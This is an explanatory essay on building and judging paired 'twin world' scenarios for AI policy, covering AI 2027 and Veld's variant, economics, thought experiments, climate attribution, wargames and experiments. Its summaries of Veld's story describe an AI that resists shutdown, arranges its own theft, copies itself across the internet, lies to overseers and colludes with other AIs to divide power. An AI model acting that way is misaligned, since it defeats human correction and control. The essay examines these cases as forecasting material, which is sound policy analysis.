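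Some events in one world have no counterpart in the other. If a vaccine saves someone's life, any children they have later exist only in the world with the vaccine. A treaty's inspections likewise happen only in the treaty world, so the author has to make up how they go, and should give the inspectors an ordinary mix of good and bad luck.

### Steven Veld's version of *AI 2027*

Steven Veld followed many of these rules when he wrote the AI Futures Project's variation on *AI 2027*, published in January 2026. His two "independent variables" are the presence of close rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and an Agent-4 that resists shutdown. The second change fixes a flaw Kokotajlo admits in the original slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

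Most of what follows comes from one change or the other. The three companies compete for customers, so they release powerful models sooner. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, four patients die, and the public and the government become alarmed earlier than in the original. With more companies there are also more kinds of AI, and Elaris's model, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned. Officials have Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, and the President orders Agent-4 shut down.

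Agent-4 expects this and has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then spreads its own files across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, more than a dozen of which accept. By December 2027 it and a Chinese AI have influence over many countries' weapons. They bargain with Elara-3, and the three AIs divide up outer space, leaving people Earth and a quarter of space. They also design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty and, in secret, their own deal.

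Veld kept the original timeline because changing too many things at once "would muddy the analysis". He thinks much of the story would unfold the same way in 2030 or 2035, and that the speed of progress once AI takes over research matters more. Keeping the timeline makes the two stories easier to compare, but close rivals might bring the dates forward by spending more, or push them back by using chips to serve customers instead of doing research.

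He also admits to several smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion matters more. He adds that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. To see how much a small change can matter, suppose each company has an independent 20 percent chance of aligning its AI. At least one of three companies then succeeds 49 percent of the time. If easier alignment raises each company's chance to 30 percent, that figure rises to 66 percent. Going from one company to three adds 29 points and easier alignment adds 17, but a reader who remembers only the two headline changes would attribute all 46 to the added rivals.

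Veld was surprised that a story with such a different middle ended so much like the original slowdown. He first tried to write an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations, but both had problems. He can't tell whether this shows "a lack of imagination on my part" or something about the world. He had borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, which is some evidence for the first explanation.

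Another choice made the endings more alike. Veld thinks the AIs' deal could plausibly either hold or collapse into world war. He wrote the version where it holds, in large part because it was easier to model. If he had written the collapse, nobody would have remarked on the resemblance. Kokotajlo finds the plot a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. Better evidence would come from giving the opening chapters to several people who have never read *AI 2027* and seeing where their stories end.

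### Holding too much fixed

People's behaviour can differ between the two worlds even when the background is the same. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) is about predicting what a car's cameras would have shown if the car had moved differently, and it defines the answer as one in which the other road users move as they did. Holding behaviour fixed may be a reasonable shortcut for a short stretch of road, but a government that learns of a treaty will not carry on as it did.

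The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made the classic argument against assuming that people will behave the same way under a new policy. Governments compared policies with statistical models of how people had spent, invested and set prices in the past. But people act on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations, so it also changes the behavior that the model's equations describe. Lucas concluded that such a model could be excellent at short-term forecasting and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy.

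One of his examples is a tax credit that pays part of the cost of new machines. Earlier economists had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms thought any credit would be permanent. Governments that want to fight a recession offer a temporary credit because it encourages firms to buy now. Suppose a machine costs $100, the credit is 10 percent, firms need a return of 14 percent a year, and 15 percent of the machine wears out each year. Leaving out profit taxes, the cost of owning it for one year depends on what firms expect:

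| What firms expect | Cost of owning the machine for a year |
|---|---|
| No credit now or later | $100 × 1.14 − $85 = $29.00 |
| A permanent credit | $90 × 1.14 − 0.85 × $90 = $26.10 |
| A credit this year only | $90 × 1.14 − $85 = $17.60 |

In every row, firms subtract the value of the worn machine at next year's price. The permanent credit saves them $2.90 and the temporary one $11.40, about four times as much. Lucas also considered a credit that governments switch on for one year and off for an average of five. Its effect was about 4.5 times the standard estimate, because firms also put off buying when they hope a credit will return. In an extreme case, where the credit keeps coming and going, the effect was about 7 times the standard estimate. Lucas acknowledged that the gap would probably be smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

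Expectations also matter in a twin in which Washington pauses the largest AI training runs. Companies that expect the pause to last six months will stockpile chips and prepare a bigger run for when it ends. If they expect it to be permanent, they may sell the chips, move abroad or spend the money on lobbying. An author who copies the companies' behaviour from the baseline will miss these responses. Economists answered Lucas by building models on things that policy was less likely to change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. Scenario authors can similarly give each actor the same aims, resources and knowledge as in the baseline at the point of divergence, then work out the actions again.

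### Defences that stand still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were. In the race ending, the germs that kill nearly everyone spread unnoticed until the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. People with medicine that good, he argues, should also have much better defences against germs.

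Buterin estimates that better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by another factor of 3, and modestly boosting their immune systems by another 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would instead pass to fewer than one on average and die out. The defences wouldn't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

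He makes similar arguments about hacking, where software developers could use AI to find their own bugs before release, and about persuasion, where people could have a loyal AI to warn them about manipulation. He says all this works only if the hostile AI doesn't already control local security forces everywhere, can't hack every defence at once, and hasn't talked people out of defending themselves. He concedes that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts, and that his case is stronger if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

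Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare such defences quickly enough. But nobody in the race ending knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading AIs could also use their head start to absorb their competitors or drive them out of business, leaving the AIs that are planning the attack as the only systems able to design the defences. In the same discussion, Abram Demski adds that these AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor version of it.

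If they are right, the defences fail for a reason within the story, not through an oversight in the writing. But the story would need to show this happening. For example, somebody might propose air filters for public buildings in 2028, and the AI would steer the money elsewhere without arousing suspicion. Tom Davidson doubts that it could do this so easily. A company's staff could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas for defence and treat any good idea missing from the AI's own list as a warning. Kokotajlo expects that staff would disagree about what such a gap meant, much as the public disagrees today about whether an AI company's neglect of governance reforms is sinister.

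Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence is extremely dangerous, gives a practical reason to expect defences to lag. He asks why nobody built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His example shows that people often don't build defences in advance, but it is weaker evidence about a world where AI can build them in weeks.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version, with a page on defences that people could start building now, another on where the story departs from *AI 2027*, and up to three on what happens next. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the tools, and when. A reader, shanzson, took up the idea in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a version inspired by Buterin's argument.

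Veld's scenario includes a rival with an aligned AI. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent and settle for a bargain. Buterin's argument therefore looks stronger in a world of close competitors than in the one Kokotajlo and his co-authors described, as long as at least one competitor succeeds at alignment. Demski doubts that extra companies would help much, since they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

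### Signs of a bad twin

Luck that falls mostly on one side is a warning sign. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from a research institute that is very pessimistic about controlling superintelligence, criticizes the slowdown ending for "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles." Readers can check this kind of criticism by asking whether the change made each lucky event more likely. The committee's vote to slow down brings in dozens of outside researchers, so it isn't very surprising that somebody catches Agent-4 lying. But the vote doesn't explain why Agent-4 then gives up without resisting.

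Buffalo and colleagues suggest a stricter test for simulations, which is to add a placebo vaccine that protects nobody. If the epidemic then turns out differently, the two runs weren't sharing their random draws properly, though matching results don't prove that they were. A scenario author could similarly move the treaty's signing ceremony from Geneva to Vienna and rewrite the rest of the story without looking at the first version. If one version ends in peace and the other in war, the outcome depends more on the author's choices than on the events.

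Actors who stop responding are harder to notice, because readers have to look for something missing. Suppose AI companies spend two years and a great deal of money fighting the treaty. If their lobbyists disappear from the story the day after the Senate ratifies it, the author has forgotten them. Real companies would probably try to weaken the rules, sue the inspectors or help the treaty's opponents in the next election.

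New causes can also enter midway. In Veld's story, the hospital deaths follow from the rush to sell AI, which follows from the close rivals, so they belong in the second world. The easier alignment doesn't follow from either change, and readers can allow for it only because he mentions it. Suppose that in 2029 a scientist in a treaty world discovers a cheap way to detect hidden data centres. If she made the discovery only because the treaty's inspectorate paid for her research, it is an effect of the treaty. If she would have made it in 2029 anyway, it belongs in both worlds. If the money let her finish two years sooner, the baseline should have it in 2031.

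## What supports the claimed difference between the worlds

Paired worlds can share the same chance events and include actors who respond to the change, but still be wrong about how much the change matters. Suppose an author carefully writes one world with a treaty and one without, and concludes that the treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. A minister will want to know whether that estimate came from the author's judgment, a model, a game in which players acted out the scenario, or an experiment that measured part of the effect.

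### The author's judgement

Most published pairs of AI scenarios rest on judgement. When the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's variation on *AI 2027*, it explained that most of the divergence from the original came from extrapolating what the writers thought would happen. Scientists use imagined cases too, so philosophers have long argued about whether such a case can teach anything its author didn't already believe.

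Galileo is said to have refuted, by reasoning alone, the theory that heavier bodies fall faster. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, then by that theory the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. These can't both be true, so the theory must be wrong.

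The philosopher John Norton thinks cases like this are ordinary arguments in "picturesque clothing". Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, claims that whatever we learn from a thought experiment comes from its premises, whether the author states them or not. The story may make the argument more persuasive, but it can't make it better supported. On this view, a reader should turn a pair of scenarios back into a list of premises and check each one. For the claim in *AI 2027* that the committee's vote decides whether people stay in control, the list would include these:

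| Premise | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain can slow down for months and stay ahead | The real leader's lead was zero to two months in February 2026 |
| Agent-4 lets people shut it down | Veld's Agent-4 resists and ends up sharing power |
| Researchers can align weaker AI within a few months | The authors themselves call their alignment assumptions optimistic |
| People don't use AI to prepare defences in the race ending | Buterin thinks they would |

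Norton's main evidence is that thought experiments can contradict each other. In one of his examples, somebody cuts a long rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of the same size, and takes both into deep space. The rod then drifts at an angle towards the slot while staying parallel to it. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction of their motion. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving, so it shrinks and passes through. Seen from the rod, the plate is moving, so the slot shrinks and the rod shouldn't fit. The mistake is a hidden premise that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view. They are parallel as seen from the plate but tilted relative to each other as seen from the rod, which lets the longer rod through the shorter slot.

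Two scenarios can contradict each other because they start from different premises. The dispute between Buterin and Kokotajlo over defences against engineered germs, for example, depends on whether anybody has a trustworthy AI to design the defences. Readers who only compare how believable the two accounts are will miss that premise.

Other philosophers think the story itself provides some of the support. Tamar Szabó Gendler uses Galileo's stones to argue, in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), that reasoning about particular things in an imaginary scenario can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. Elgin's *Understanding* (1993) compares experiments with works of art because both draw attention to features they have. All paint is viscous, but Jackson Pollock's drips and clots make the viscosity stand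 out. On her account, thought experiments are scientific fictions, and novels are thought experiments too. A scenario could similarly make readers notice how few people would decide what to do with a dangerous AI, a fact they may have known but never considered.

The AI Futures Project's experience fits this view. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the team realized that each country would need technology to check on the other, and that much of it didn't exist. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how they went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They already knew that checking compliance would be a problem, but they hadn't accounted for it in the scenario's timeline.

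Norton can answer that an argument can also show people that their beliefs conflict. Russell's paradox is only an argument, yet it overturned the accepted idea of a set. Once the team had noticed the missing technology, they could also state the premise that an agreement needs verification, which takes years to develop. Gendler and Elgin may be right about how writers discover such premises, but readers can still check them in the way Norton suggests. Elgin's theory also allows a fiction to improve our understanding without being true. Briesen (2021) explains in *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding* that the theory shifts the focus from knowledge and truth to a kind of understanding that doesn't have to be strictly factual. A pair of stories could therefore help the minister understand treaties without giving any support to the figure of 10 points.

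### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against treating stories as evidence in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that people bring up films like *The Terminator* in discussions of AI as if they were reports of real events. Even people who know better may start from the film and adjust their views from there. He also pointed out that a novelist has to choose one outcome even when several are possible, so a story doesn't give a probability distribution.

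Bayes' rule shows when a story counts as evidence. Let *H* be the claim that the treaty works and *E* the fact that an author has produced a believable story in which it does. Then

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds of *H* before × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*).

A talented author who has already chosen the ending can write the story whether or not the treaty works, so the fraction is 1 and the story should change nobody's mind. Suppose instead that the author writes forward, gives up if the plot stops making sense, and would finish a believable story 90 percent of the time if the treaty works and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't. The fraction is then 90/60, or 1.5, and a reader who gave the treaty a 50 percent chance of working should raise that to 60 percent.

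How well a scenario supports the claimed difference depends on drafts that readers never see. If an author tries ten treaties and publishes the only one with a happy ending, the author has learned a lot about the other nine, but readers see one success. Readers would learn more from a list of the abandoned drafts and why they failed than from a more polished version of the published story.

Booth and colleagues (2009) group scenarios and counterfactual histories as "modal narratives", stories about what could happen or could have happened. A good story can show that a treaty could lead to safety, but an effect of 10 points is a claim about how often events would follow that path, and it needs another kind of support.

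### Simulating the weather twice

Climate scientists have the best-developed practice of comparing worlds. To find out how much human emissions contributed to a heatwave, they simulate the climate as it is and a climate without human warming, run each simulation many times, and count how often such a heatwave occurs. If its probability in a given year is P₁ with warming and P₀ without, warming has made it P₁/P₀ times as likely.

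In June 2021, a heatwave broke temperature records in the northwestern United States and western Canada by several degrees. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) combined climate models with weather records and estimated that such an event now happens about once in 1,000 years, and would be at least 150 times rarer in a world without human-caused warming. They also estimated that the heatwave was about 2°C hotter than an equally rare one would have been in the late nineteenth century.

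Because the temperatures were so far outside the historical range, these probabilities depend on the strong assumption that the heatwave came from the same statistical distribution as earlier ones. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues (2022) found the temperatures well above the upper limit of distributions fitted to past data, and had little confidence in such estimates. They instead simulated this heatwave with the same weather pattern in each world, and found that warming had made it about 0.8 to 1°C hotter.

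Climate researchers call this the *storyline* approach. They take the weather pattern as given and estimate how warming changed its consequences. The two studies are compatible because 2°C is the difference between equally rare heatwaves in two climates, while 0.8 to 1°C is how much hotter warming made one heatwave. The storyline figure also leaves out any effect warming had on how often that weather pattern occurs.

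A pair of AI stories fixes a situation, such as a company with a misaligned AI and a rival two months behind, and follows what happens after each of two decisions. At best, the pair can show how much the choice matters in that situation. Estimating how likely the situation is requires other evidence.

The climate researcher Theodore Shepherd, a leading advocate of storylines, gives a reason for using them that also applies to AI. Scientists understand well how warmer air and seas add heat and moisture to the weather, but they are much less sure how warming changes the winds. Fixing the wind pattern lets them calculate the part they understand. Someone writing a treaty pair could similarly fix the diplomacy, assume that inspectors get into every data centre, and work out how much computing power the treaty removes. The calculation wouldn't settle the harder question of whether leaders would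 trust each other.

AI scenarios lack the support that climate models have. Climate models use physical laws that hold in both worlds, and scientists can test the models against a century of records. The heatwave also happened, so scientists could check the baseline simulation against it. Nobody has comparable laws for how governments react to superintelligence, and in most pairs of AI scenarios neither world has happened.

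### Changing one number in a model of AI progress

Some parts of an AI scenario are regular enough to model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. On its interactive website, users can change one setting, rerun the model and see how far the dates move. Because everything else in the program stays the same, that change must account for the whole difference between the two runs, which no author can guarantee when writing a story.

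This guarantee applies only inside the model, because the size of the difference depends on equations that both runs share. To take an invented example, suppose AI multiplies a company's research labour, *L*, by 30, while the computing power available for experiments, *C*, stays at 1. Two simple formulas for research output, *R*, treat labour and compute as equally important:

| Formula | Output before | Output with 30 times the labour |
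|---|---|---|
| *R* = √(*L* × *C*) | 1 | 5.5 |
| *R* = 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*) | 1 | 1.9 |

In the second formula, experiments become a bottleneck, so extra labour can never more than double output. Both pairs of runs isolate the effect of the extra labour perfectly, but one estimate is almost three times the other. Evidence about how much research depends on experiments could help choose between the formulas, but rerunning them could not.

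The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Its early dates, with superintelligence around mid-2031, come from full automation of coding and AI with superhuman research judgement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether its broad conclusions hold in a simpler model with 8 parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. The simpler model doesn't need either of those capabilities, but its median date for AI doing more than 99 percent of AI research and development is still late 2032. In most of its runs, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

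This test is useful because a conclusion that survives without a doubtful assumption doesn't depend on it. But the simpler model was based on the original, and its forecast assumes that compute and algorithms will keep improving at current rates. A treaty would aim to slow that improvement. A user could lower the growth of compute to represent the treaty, but would also have to guess whether companies would respond by putting more effort into algorithms or whether governments would hide chips, and the model would give a date even if those guesses were wrong.

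The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much a single assumption can matter. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Eleven months later, the acceleration at Anthropic made the new estimate look too low. A paired run on the December model would still have isolated the effect of any setting precisely, but the result would have depended on a speed-up estimate that later looked too low.

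### Letting other people supply the responses

A tabletop exercise brings in other people's judgement. An author who favours a treaty may not think of the best way to cheat on it, but a player trying to win for China has a reason to look for it. The AI Futures Project thinks its exercises produce stories that are roughly "in equilibrium", meaning each actor has already taken the actions that serve it best, given what the others are doing. One reader of *Scenario Scrutiny* objected that real leaders often act out of ego or on a whim.

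*Intelligence Rising*, the best-documented game about advanced AI, puts players in charge of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as they race to build "radically transformative AI". Its results come from Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, who reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. They found these patterns:

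- Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private.
- American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing, and the side that was losing often turned to military force.
- Players stole model weights or algorithms so often that some found out late in the game that they had lost their lead.
- Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, and games in which players paused before reaching human-level AI often avoided disaster.

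The finding about pauses doesn't establish that pausing works, because nobody assigned some games to pause and others to continue. Players who agree to pause are probably also better at negotiating and more worried about AI, and either trait might have led to a good ending without a pause. The comparison is a conditional forecast, P(good ending | pause), and imposing a pause on a less cooperative group could have a much smaller effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves call the pauses "perhaps less realistic".

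Some patterns may also come from the game's design. It puts players in conditions that resemble a race, so it isn't surprising that they race. The designers made AI improve faster in the game than they expected in reality, to give players a sense of how quickly things might move. They were chagrined when the faster schedule proved more accurate than their own estimates. But they didn't foresee how important small startups would become.

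The facilitators who drew these lessons had also designed the game and written the study. Players tended to be young, affluent, highly educated Europeans and North Americans, and they were less comfortable playing Chinese officials than Western ones. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The people whose responses a game adds to a scenario may therefore have much in common with the scenario's author.

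RAND has run shorter exercises with people closer to government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one called *Robot Insurgency*, in which participants spend two hours playing senior officials who advise the President. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and power systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and have spread around the world.

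In all four runs, the response depended on who was to blame. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war, which might require moving forces quickly to deter an invasion of Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they highly valued being able to trace an attack quickly.

This finding is useful for scenario authors because it identifies a fact that could send two worlds in different directions. But all four groups received the same news, so the exercise didn't compare worlds. A paired version would tell half the groups that the agents were Chinese weapons and the other half that nobody controlled them, and keep everything else the same. Even then, four runs would be too few, because the groups were so different:

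| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

If run 4 had ended differently from run 3, the reason might have been the officials in the room. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. That makes sense for an exercise meant to find out what officials would need in a crisis, but it adds another difference between the runs. Smith and colleagues say they would need many more runs before judging which policies are best.

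In a second RAND exercise, participants who heard the same scenario made different recommendations because they believed different things about AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, summarize six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have done it first. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried more about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

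Suppose a treaty raises the chance of a peaceful ending from 50 to 70 percent, a very large effect. With three games of each version, the treaty version would have more peaceful endings only 54 percent of the time. The two would tie 28 percent of the time, and the treaty would look harmful in the other 17 percent. Researchers would need about 90 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. The total, about 180 games, is more than four times the number *Intelligence Rising* reviewed in nearly four years.

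One player's clever move can still be useful. If a group finds a way to hide a data centre from inspectors, the scenario's author has to deal with that loophole, even if other groups would rarely find it. Games are therefore much better at finding responses the author missed than at measuring the difference between the worlds.

### Assigning people to futures at random

Experiments can measure an effect directly by randomly assigning people to different versions of the future. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The science fiction science method*, propose doing this with technologies that don't exist yet. Researchers describe or simulate a future technology, change one feature of it for some participants, and record what people say and do. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the changed feature explains any difference too large to put down to chance.

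Their main example is their own work on driverless cars, which began appearing in 2016. Participants considered whether a car in an unavoidable crash should protect its passengers or save as many people as possible. They wanted other people's cars to save the most lives but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. In one of these studies, the median participant rated the likelihood of buying a driverless car at 59 out of 100 if the government did not regulate this choice, and at 21 if it required cars to save the most lives. The regulation could therefore lead to more deaths if it kept people in cars with human drivers, who might crash more often. The study measured a difference between two imagined worlds that differed only in this rule, and a writer who assumed that a humane rule would be popular might have missed it.

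The team later built the Moral Machine, a website that showed people pairs of possible crashes and asked which the car should choose. It collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world, and the choices differed between cultures. Other researchers had participants experience the dilemma in virtual reality.

Rahwan and colleagues identify three ways in which these results could fail to carry over to the real future:

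- People are bad at predicting their own reactions, even to familiar situations.
- The technology may turn out differently. Early in the century, researchers asked people how they would feel about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, and nanotechnology did not develop in that direction.
- Society may change in the meantime. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept care robots.

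The driverless-car studies already illustrate the problem of changing technology. They asked people about buying a car, but by 2024 the best-known driverless cars were Waymo's taxis in San Francisco, which passengers don't own. A company chooses how its taxis behave, regardless of what people would pay for a car that protects them.

Rahwan and colleagues also say which topics the method can't handle. Their example is from Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which free supersonic flying cars bring about the collapse of nation states. No laboratory can reproduce that, because the technology is too far off to specify, the effect takes years or generations, and the cars change so much else that participants can't imagine living in that world. They recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes and whose effects are moderate and quick. For AI, they suggest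 narrow uses, such as medical triage, over "civilization-changing scenarios".

Most paired scenarios about AI concern these larger changes. Researchers can randomly assign 1,000 people to read about one of two versions of a treaty, but they can't randomize whether China signs it. A survey of how people think a government should respond isn't evidence of how a cabinet would respond under pressure from its army and its donors.

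Experiments can still support single steps in a story. The claim that a treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe breaks down into steps that call for different kinds of evidence:

| Step | Possible support |
|---|---|
| Voters would punish a government caught cheating | An experiment that varies what people read about the cheating |
| Governments keep to the treaty | Games, and the record of earlier arms treaties |
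| Having fewer chips delays dangerous AI | A model rerun with less compute |
| The delay makes AI safer | Mostly the author's judgement |

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that governments keep to the treaty, a 70 percent chance that having fewer chips then delays dangerous AI, and that such a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The treaty would then lower the risk by 0.7 × 0.7 × 20, or about 10 points. If the author can say only that the delay would lower the risk by 4 to 30 points, the treaty could lower it by 2 to 15, and no further experiment on voters would narrow that range much.

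### Stories written by machines

Language models can draft a story in seconds and redraft it with one thing changed, so writers can now produce many more pairs than they could by hand. However, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, note that scenarios written by language models read smoothly but often become inconsistent, and that invented facts make them less credible. These weaknesses matter especially in a pair, because readers may mistake an error in one story for an effect of the change. For example, two stories might differ only in whether a treaty is signed, and a chip factory might burn down in both. If the factory is later running again, with no explanation, only in the story with the treaty, readers may credit the treaty with rebuilding it.

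Polyscene, the system built by Abdelwahed and colleagues, uses explicit rules and no language model. An analyst lists the facts at the start, the actions each actor can take, what each actor wants and what can never happen. The program then finds every outcome the actors could reach within a set number of events. The example is the oil crisis of 1973, in which war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil exporters respond with an embargo. Under one rule, the exporters must be united to impose an embargo, and nothing in the example can reunite them after a split. In a twin world where they have already split at the start, no sequence of events leads to an embargo, and the analyst can point to the rule responsible. This is almost exactly the kind of argument that Norton thinks lies behind every thought experiment.

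The researchers also tested Polyscene against real events. They gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Polyscene produced eight scenarios, which together put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three that had gone to war by the start of 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2 percent of the time. On shipping, its scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

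These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had started, and knowledge of the outcome could have influenced those choices. Polyscene also doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, so it can show whether a treaty removes every route to war within five events, but not how much the treaty lowers the risk of war.

Averaging many stories from a language model reduces the effect of luck on the estimated difference between worlds, but it doesn't remove the model's biases. Suppose a treaty improves a world's score by 3 points, and the difference measured from a single pair has a standard deviation of about 14, as in the earlier example of worlds written independently. The average of 1,000 pairs would have a standard error of less than half a point. But if the language model tends to give treaty stories happy endings, and this adds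 5 points each time, the average will be about 8 and the standard error will be just as small. Models trained since April 2025 may also have learned from *AI 2027* and the many responses to it, so if their stories end the same way, that is weak confirmation.

Language models can also act as players. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame about an imaginary Arctic crisis with defence attachés from NATO countries. According to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the aim was to test whether an AI system could credibly simulate a state, including its strategic aims, institutions and limits on escalation. An AI player could remove the main obstacle to paired games. It can play the same crisis hundreds of times with only one fact changed, and it keeps no memory of earlier rounds unless it is given a record of them.

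Experts can find an AI player credible just because its moves look like those a government would make. In a pair of worlds, the moves must also change by the right amount when the author changes one fact, and Bai's forecasting programs failed to make this kind of adjustment. One way to check an AI player would be to have it replay crises that researchers have already run with human teams, both with and without the change, and compare how much the change affected its moves and theirs.

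## Testing a policy against several baselines

Models, games and experiments can help show what a policy does in one baseline. Suppose a treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in a world where AI research suddenly speeds up. A minister still has to ask what the treaty would do if progress stalled, or if the main danger came from criminals using AI. The same policy might help in one world and do nothing, or do harm, in another.

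### Scenario scrutiny

In 2025 the AI Futures Project described how an author can check a single policy by writing a story about it:

1. Write the default future, meaning what will probably happen without the policy.
2. Insert the policy and ask what happens next.
3. Check whether each actor is already doing whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If somebody isn't, explain why.
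4. If the policy doesn't change the outcome, look for a future in which it would. Then ask how likely that future is, and how far you had to bend the default to get there.

The project's main example is liability. Under a strict liability law, a company pays for harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care. Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026 and events then follow *AI 2027*. By late 2027, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Continuing could mean losing control of the AI, and shutting it down would give China the lead. The law may have prevented some risky product releases, but it hardly affects this choice, because a possible lawsuit matters little next to either danger and the courts may not survive an AI takeover.

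An author who wants the law to matter has to start from a different baseline. For example, criminals might use a chatbot to attack a hospital, which sues the developer, and other companies tighten their safeguards to avoid being sued. The AI Futures Project accepts that misuse may be some people's main worry, and that liability could be a useful part of a larger package. It objects when people who expect a race and misaligned AI still propose liability as the answer. The exercise therefore shows which future supporters of liability must have in mind, but it can't show that liability is a bad policy.

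Scenario scrutiny can expose several other weaknesses:

| Weakness | Example | Question for the author |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant words with little content | "Democratic, multinational" development of AGI | Who decides what, and how? |
| A bad analogy | Retraining workers, as after earlier waves of automation | What if AI can also do the jobs they retrain for? |
| A goal nobody has thought past | Beating China to AGI | What would Washington do with a one-year lead? |
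| Actors who ignore their own interests | An international safety agreement | Why is no government looking for a way out of it? |
| Inconsistency | A pause before AI can automate coding | How would each side check on the other? |

The last row comes from the project's own work. Its writers added their crash programme for verification technology after realizing that a pause would be much harder without it. They say this also changed which policies they wanted governments to adopt now.

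Kokotajlo has since qualified the point. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he said governments could start a pause without new technology by sending inspectors to check that the chips are switched off. The chips would then earn nothing until engineers had built data centres that outsiders could monitor, which he thought would take 6 to 18 months in a crash programme. He estimated that developing and making the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The early programme would therefore make a pause much cheaper.

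The AI Futures Project sees failure to write a plausible story in which a policy solves the hard problems as a serious warning sign, but writing one proves much less. The project compares such a story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to earn the builder the contract.

The project also lists drawbacks of the method. A story has to pick one path, and it would be awkward to write that the government nationalizes AI "with 38% probability". Readers can't tell which details matter, so they may argue about minor ones. A busy official can read a list of principles much faster. Authors may also grow more confident after writing in detail, even though they skipped the parts that confused them.

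According to the project, the biggest risk may be relying too much on the scenario one has written, partly because people tend to think easily imagined events are more likely (the simulation heuristic). Its remedy is to recommend policies that would work in many plausible worlds and to write scenarios with different starting conditions.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

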